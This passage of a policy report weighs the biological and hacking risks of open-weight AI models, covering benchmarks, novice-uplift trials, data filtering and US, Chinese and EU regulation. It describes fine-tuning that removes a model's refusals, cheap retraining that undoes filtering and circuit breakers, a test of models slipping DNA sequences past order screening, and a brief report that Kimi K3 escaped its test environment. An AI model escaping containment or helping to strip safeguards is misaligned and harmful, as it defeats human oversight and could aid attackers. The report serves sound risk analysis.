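| Practical virology, text questions only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

On the first three tests, a model must pick all the correct statements and no incorrect ones from a list of four to ten, so guessing rarely works. All 13 models beat the expert score on the pathogen test, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so the comparison probably understates what they could do in their own laboratories.

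Reflection AI tested no closed models, so its results don't show how far open-weight models lag in biology. But the lag no longer matters much for the ability these tests measure. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, already scored 38.6% on the text questions of an earlier version of the virology test, compared with 22.6% for human experts, according to *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security. The leading model in the test's original results scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, though that figure may cover a different set of questions. If answering virologists' questions were the main obstacle to an attack, open-weight models would have removed it almost two years ago.

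Reflection AI also ran two tests in which models used software tools to work with DNA sequences. In the first, models designed fragments that a laboratory could join together, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. The second measured whether models could get sequences past the checks meant to catch dangerous orders. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, as judged by three other AI models. Nobody ordered any DNA, and ten sequences are too few to support firm conclusions. The second result is still worrying because order screening is one of the few defences that work against many pathogens.

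#### What the models refuse

Most open-weight models answer most dangerous biology questions even when unmodified. On 398 high-risk requests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. All 13 answered at least 97% of a set of harmless biology questions, so the stricter models were not simply refusing biology questions in general.

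In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. It treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model because they don't cover copies with the refusals removed.

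### Whether models help novices

Two controlled studies published in February 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much AI helps beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based problems. Some had access to several leading closed models of 2025, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, which suggests that the novices used them poorly.

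*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

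Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So their trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a doubling.

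The two studies are compatible, because knowing what to do is different from being able to do it by hand. In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The models often made mistakes when participants needed exact sequences and reagents, a weakness that better models could fix.

Neither study applies directly to an attacker who has downloaded a model in late 2026, because both used closed models from around mid-2025. With a six-month lag, open-weight models would have offered similar help by about the start of 2026, and today's are considerably better. Even GLM-5.2, from June 2026, roughly matches a closed model newer than any in either study.

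The most likely attackers may not be novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much AI helped, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and very few of their participants had much experience.

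#### A small trial with open weights

Reflection AI ran one of the few published trials that gave novices current open-weight models. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. If people using only the internet would all have scored zero, even a few non-zero plans would be evidence of help. Reflection AI treats the score of 56 as an outlier that makes the average unreliable. That is fair when comparing the two models,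 but when one success could be catastrophic, the rare high scorer matters most. One of the ten Kimi K3 users scored that high, so the true rate of such users could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%.

### Training a model to be dangerous before release

All these tests use models roughly as their developers released them, but an attacker can train a downloaded model further. In August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous such training could make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could do a lot of extra training but could not build such a model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

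First, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, so an attacker could remove the refusals and lose almost no useful ability. They then trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser, because browsing had greatly improved earlier models' results on such problems.

The altered model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. The released model had refused long written questions about biological threats and scored zero, while the altered one beat the expert score of about 20%. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that task.

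OpenAI compared these results with existing models and with a fixed danger level it calls "High", at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point. On SecureBio's tests, the altered model was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that the altered model did not reach "High". OpenAI then published the original weights but not the altered ones.

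Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so their comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do with other open-weight models. But their training data was limited, and an attacker with more data might get further. The same approach barely helped when they tried it on hacking. The model already complied with hacking requests, and its failures came mostly from poor planning and tool use, both of which models have since become much better at.

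#### How far other developers followed

Other developers have been readier to compare their models with existing ones than to adopt the worst-case training. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its 32-billion-parameter coding model did no better in biology than three existing open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. Meta did not test the model after harmful training because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it plans to explore such tests. The assumption is weak, because novices can download copies that experts have already altered. Reflection AI also describes no harmful training in its biology assessment of Beam.

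The standard for comparison also rose across these releases. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek-R1, Meta used gpt-oss as part of its baseline, and Reflection AI judged Beam against models such as Kimi K3. Each developer concluded that its release added little. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test, but it led GLM-5.2 by only 0.3 points, so Reflection AI could reasonably call the difference immaterial. Wallace and colleagues had warned about the cumulative effect of such small steps and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

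### Removing the knowledge from the training data

Since anyone can train refusals away, some researchers have tried to make models that never learn the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with documents related to biological threats removed.

A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. Another version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

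O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge using questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They first removed questions that models could answer without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and somewhat better when they could compare the options.

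The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models still had much less of that knowledge than the ordinary one. Attackers can usually undo earlier kinds of safeguards, which developers add after the main training, within a few hundred steps. Some of those safeguards fail even when a user retrains the model on unrelated text, but such retraining did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

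#### What filtering costs

The filtered models did as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge, common sense and reading. But these were small models with modest abilities, and school and college biology tests can't measure what a working virologist would lose. Much of the discarded text was probably legitimate science. Vaccine researchers need some of the same facts as attackers, so a filter that makes a model less useful to attackers will also make it less useful to researchers.

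A mild data filter may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This fits the results of *Deep Ignorance*. If 1,000 documents explain a fact, a model can still learn it from 500 of them, so a filter has to remove nearly all of them.

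#### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. A web browser could supply such passages automatically, and Beam can take in a million tokens at once, or roughly a hundred research papers. The harm is limited because a user who can find the right papers already has part of what the model would have provided. But the model can still explain the papers and apply them to the user's problem.

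Another technique, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It did stop models from using the supplied passages, and it worked well combined with filtering. But the safeguards on every model failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the information.

The retraining attack was also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or less than $150 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could spend several thousand times as much. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get than computing power, since an earlier team had spent more than $200,000 on the harmless datasets and tests that O'Brien's team used. Even if that is true, nobody can yet claim that filtering would stop a well-funded group.

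Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small number of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies such as abusive language. It may also work poorly against hacking, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. This might explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro remained so good at attacking networks after Moonshot AI cut its hacking data.

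By November 2026, open-weight developers had still not made it standard practice to filter weapons knowledge out of training data. Reflection AI removed sexual content and personal data from Beam's training text but put off filtering for specific dangers until future models.

### Whether current open weights add meaningful risk

The developers of gpt-oss, Code World Model and Beam all concluded that their releases added little biological risk. The laboratory trial gives this conclusion some support, since about 95% of the novices failed even with leading models and a fully equipped laboratory. *MIT Technology Review*'s Japanese edition reports that many scientists think existing precautions against AI-designed biological weapons are sufficient. Closed models may offer similar help anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information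 from closed models despite their safeguards.

Leading developers and the British and American government institutes treat an attack as a credible possibility, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). *Red Lines* adds that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons have left out Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones.

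The best argument for concern comes from closed developers' own decisions. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological misuse. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent. Open-weight models have probably reached a similar level of ability since then, but attackers can remove any safeguards built into them. If the 2025 precautions were necessary, today's open-weight models carry the risk those precautions were meant to contain. The closed developers may have been too cautious, since they acted without proof of danger. But it is hard to defend both their safeguards and the open release of equally capable models.

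A larger laboratory trial could settle much of this by comparing three groups: one with only the internet, one with a closed model and its normal safeguards, and one with a current open-weight model whose refusals had been removed. Some participants should have university training in biology, and the tasks should again use harmless stand-ins. If the open-weight group did no better than the internet group, current weights would add little risk from people like the participants. If both AI groups beat the internet group by the same amount, the models would provide real help, but attackers could already get it from closed models. If the open-weight group did better than both of the others, open release would clearly add risk.

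Such a trial would have to be much bigger than the one by Hong and colleagues, which had about 76 people per group. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, or around 950 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Even a clear negative result would not cover trained experts or state programmes, and it might not apply to the next generation of models. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models than those tested by the time the paper came out in February 2026.

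## Release decisions and government rules

A trial like that takes many months, and a frontier model's share of revenue typically halves within twelve weeks, so a developer has to decide without its results whether to publish a model's weights.

A developer that withholds a model's weights may keep a dangerous ability from attackers, but it will lose customers who want to run a model themselves to a rival that publishes one. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, attackers can use that instead, and withholding the weights has made no one safer. The loss of customers can also compound. *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes how open weights and low prices spread Chinese models quickly, and how wide use then leads to improvements and more users.

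Withholding a model therefore protects people only until someone else publishes an equally dangerous one. Moonshot AI promised Kimi K3's weights for the end of July 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which tied with Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index, followed about a month later. If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3 closed, it would have delayed open weights of that general ability by about a month and left the customers to Z.ai. Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3 mattered more for hacking. GLM-5.3 was far better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, and the next open-weight model that might match it, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out more than two months later.

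### The developers' options

When a developer publishes a model's weights on launch day, outside hosts and attackers get the model at the same time as paying customers. The developer therefore has to finish its safety testing before launch, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

In August 2026, Z.ai began selling access to GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws, but its score for building exploits more than doubled, which the company had not intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. According to Axios, Z.ai claims its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

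Two weeks is very little time for repairs. Maintainers in Project Glasswing took two weeks on average to write one patch, which users then had to install. If defenders halve the share of vulnerable systems every three months, as in the earlier invented example, they repair about a tenth of those systems in two weeks.

The delay was more useful for testing, but only if Z.ai was willing to cancel the release after a bad result. It had already said when the weights would come out. The Next Web notes that Z.ai had published no safety framework for its previous model, GLM-5.2, so outsiders had little way to know what result would have stopped the release.

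Delaying the release of a model's weights also gives the developer a head start over other hosts, as it did for Moonshot AI with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so you can't tell from the length of a delay whether the motive was safety or sales.

Some developers publish older or smaller models and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Meta publishes small models such as its 32-billion-parameter coding model while selling the closed Muse Spark. Amazon's Ergo is large but was about six months behind the frontier when it came out. This approach lets developers win some customers who want downloadable weights without releasing their best models.

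However, a smaller model is not necessarily safe. Z.ai published the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash under the permissive MIT licence while GLM-5.3's weights were still pending. jyn expects attackers to run this cheap model continuously.

Restrictive licences mostly affect sales. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party point to new Chinese licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees see this as a sign that developers are starting to charge users who have come to depend on their models.

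A developer that never publishes its weights keeps the most control. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI also loses business to such models. After government pressure led OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign customers.

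### Lag rules and threshold rules

A developer could promise to publish only models a set time behind the frontier. xAI came close to this in August 2025, when it published Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, and Elon Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

Under such a rule, with a required lag of L months,

highest level anyone may publish today = level of the frontier L months ago

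Suppose the best model scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, the top score rises by 14 points a year, roughly its recent pace, and a certain harmful task requires a model that scores 155. The table compares a six-month lag rule with a rule that bans publishing any model able to do the task.

| Time | Frontier | Six-month lag rule allows | Threshold rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 | up to 143 | any current model |
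| In one year | 164 | up to 157 | anything below 155 |
| In two years | 178 | up to 171 | anything below 155 |

At first the lag rule is stricter, but needlessly so, because it blocks models scoring between 143 and 150, which cannot do the harmful task. After about ten months, it allows models that can do the task. From then on, the most dangerous published model improves as fast as the frontier. A twelve-month rule would have the same result about six months later.

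A gap measured in points would protect even less, because a developer could make its older models eligible for publication by releasing a stronger closed one.

The lag rule has practical advantages. Anyone can check it against release dates. By the time an open-weight model comes out, people have also used equally capable closed models for months, and the closed models' developers have had a chance to see what criminals try to do with them. NTIA similarly called the abilities of closed models a good indicator for open ones in 2024. But low misuse of a closed model while its developer's controls are in place is weak evidence about what will happen without those controls.

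A threshold rule depends on tests, which can be wrong. Testers would have to remove the model's refusals and give it further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and allow for techniques that nobody has yet invented. The rule could also block a very useful model for years if its dangerous skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Regulators could shorten such delays by raising the threshold as defences improve, for example once companies that make DNA reliably screen their orders. They could also combine the rules by using the months of lag to test closed models and allowing publication only of those below the threshold, though the threshold would still be the part that limits the danger.

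### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The clauses that let closed developers weaken their safeguards after a rival's release differ in what they require.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

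Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the company might lower its own requirements if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the most serious risk category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model might therefore fall outside that category if another model already had the same ability.

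Open weights are the most likely trigger for such clauses, and the result could be that safeguards weaken in steps that are hard to reverse. An open-weight developer publishes a model because closed models already offer the same ability behind safeguards. A closed developer then relaxes its safeguards because anyone can download the ability. Both can correctly say that they added little to the existing risk, yet an ability that was available only behind safeguards is now available everywhere without them.

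Closed developers still have a good reason to keep their safeguards, which stop casual criminals who would never run a downloaded model. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders even though GLM-5.3 was already public, which suggests that OpenAI did not see GLM-5.3's release as a reason to drop such controls.

### The American debate

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew, restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted published ones (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for developers to make open models freely available worldwide, The Jerusalem Post reported. By July 2026, Chinese models were close behind American ones, and Washington faced three hard questions, including whether to restrict Chinese weights in the United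 States (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

#### The testing framework

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models before release. Officials showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that the government review would last 30 days. The framework also stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

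The exemption soon looked uncertain. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials at the same briefings told companies they were considering including open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

Whether it did so is not publicly known. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but not published it. In October, Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* still listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Stan's (2026) *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.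 The developers whom an extension would affect most may therefore know the least about the rules.

The reported trigger for including open-weight models, that they be "frontier-level", has the same weakness as a lag rule. If the term means equal to the best closed models of the day, a model that stays four months behind would never qualify, however dangerous it became. Setting the trigger at a fixed level of hacking or biological ability would avoid this.

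Leaving out Chinese models is defensible. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for them because it depends on cooperation (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). This does not justify exempting American open-weight models, whose developers could cooperate. Meta published one within days of the August briefings, according to the AI education firm SmarterX. A writer in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should include open weights, but concedes that closed models caused some of the most disturbing recent incidents. Security researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

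The exemption also gives open-weight developers a commercial advantage. If a model's revenue halves every twelve weeks because rivals keep improving, a closed developer that launches 30 days late loses about 22% of what the model would have earned, while an open-weight developer outside the framework loses nothing. This estimate assumes that the review delays the launch by the full 30 days. A developer could avoid the delay by submitting the model early, but officials reportedly asked for versions as close to release as possible, which makes that harder.

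#### Limits on Chinese models

By mid-October 2026, the US government had chosen narrower measures than a general ban. It had not responded to the distillation allegations by putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Later that month, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

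The Entity List would probably do little to stop downloads. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was already on it, yet Hugging Face could still use Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in to its own systems. In 2025, the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. This rule would have covered the hosting providers that many customers use to run the models, but not people running private copies.

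Congress has also considered an alternative to a ban, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

The House committees made 12 recommendations in November. The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* lists the main ones:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative
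- set a standard for where models come from, and create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison supports acting before companies become dependent, and a bill of materials would help them find a model they later needed to remove. But a company that runs its own copy of a model can switch to a better one without replacing hardware. The committees expect replacing a model to take months, compared with years for Huawei's equipment.

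#### Where the law can act

A government has the most control before a developer publishes weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints. The November rule on remote computing applies at one of them because it restricts the chips that Chinese developers rent for training. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule also requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. The rule may slow the next Chinese model, but it has no effect on weights that are already public.

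U.S. restrictions on publishing model weights could face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

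### China and the European Union

Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's government has backed open weights and that its AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. But Beijing has recently been considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models, according to a CNBC report cited in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

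On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

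The draft would not affect existing downloads, but the first publication of a new model might need a licence if it contained a listed technology. China could therefore do more than the United States to limit the supply of strong open weights, since most come from Chinese developers. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. How strictly it would treat new weights is unclear.

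The EU AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that sets extra conditions for large users does not count as open-source, so GLM-5.3's licence probably doesn't qualify.

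The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, even if they publish the weights.

This limit is fixed, so it doesn't rise with the frontier, but it measures training computation rather than danger. As training becomes more efficient, models below the limit become more capable. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half as much computation as the limit. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would reach the limit only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. A model with serious hacking capabilities could therefore fall below the limit.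 The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk, but it has to recognise the danger first, preferably before the weights are public.

### What each policy could achieve

The best reason to restrict Chinese weights is to protect the organisations that would otherwise use them. A government agency may reasonably worry that its tests missed some of a model's behaviour, or that the developer will change the licence once the agency depends on the model. Procurement bans deal with both worries and have little downside where a good alternative exists.

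Bans on Chinese models do much less against misuse. Even if every American company deleted its Chinese models, criminals abroad could still download GLM-5.3, as could criminals in the United States who ignored the ban. A ban could also leave defenders worse off, as Hugging Face would have been without GLM-5.2. Keeping a dangerous ability out of open weights altogether would require every country with a developer able to reach it, including China, to apply a similar threshold.

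An American open-weight programme would help reduce dependence on Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that American organisations don't have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Subsidies could also cover training costs that a developer can't recover when other companies host its model.

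But a programme that succeeded commercially could increase the danger. Customers have little reason to switch to an American model that trails the best Chinese open-weight models, and such a model adds little risk. A model that overtook them would attract more customers but would also be more useful to attackers. Ergo, for example, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability but outperforms it on Amazon's long software tasks, which may resemble hacking. A government could reduce this risk by funding only models that pass a threshold test before publication, though American companies might then keep using a more capable Chinese model that hasn't passed the test.

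Strengthening defences works no matter who publishes the weights. Governments can also test each new closed model and assume that open-weight models will match its hacking ability in about four months, the short end of the measured lag.

Many defenders, from volunteer software maintainers to South Korea's banks, can't act that quickly. Governments would have to pay for defences against biological threats well before any model crossed the threshold, without knowing when that would happen.
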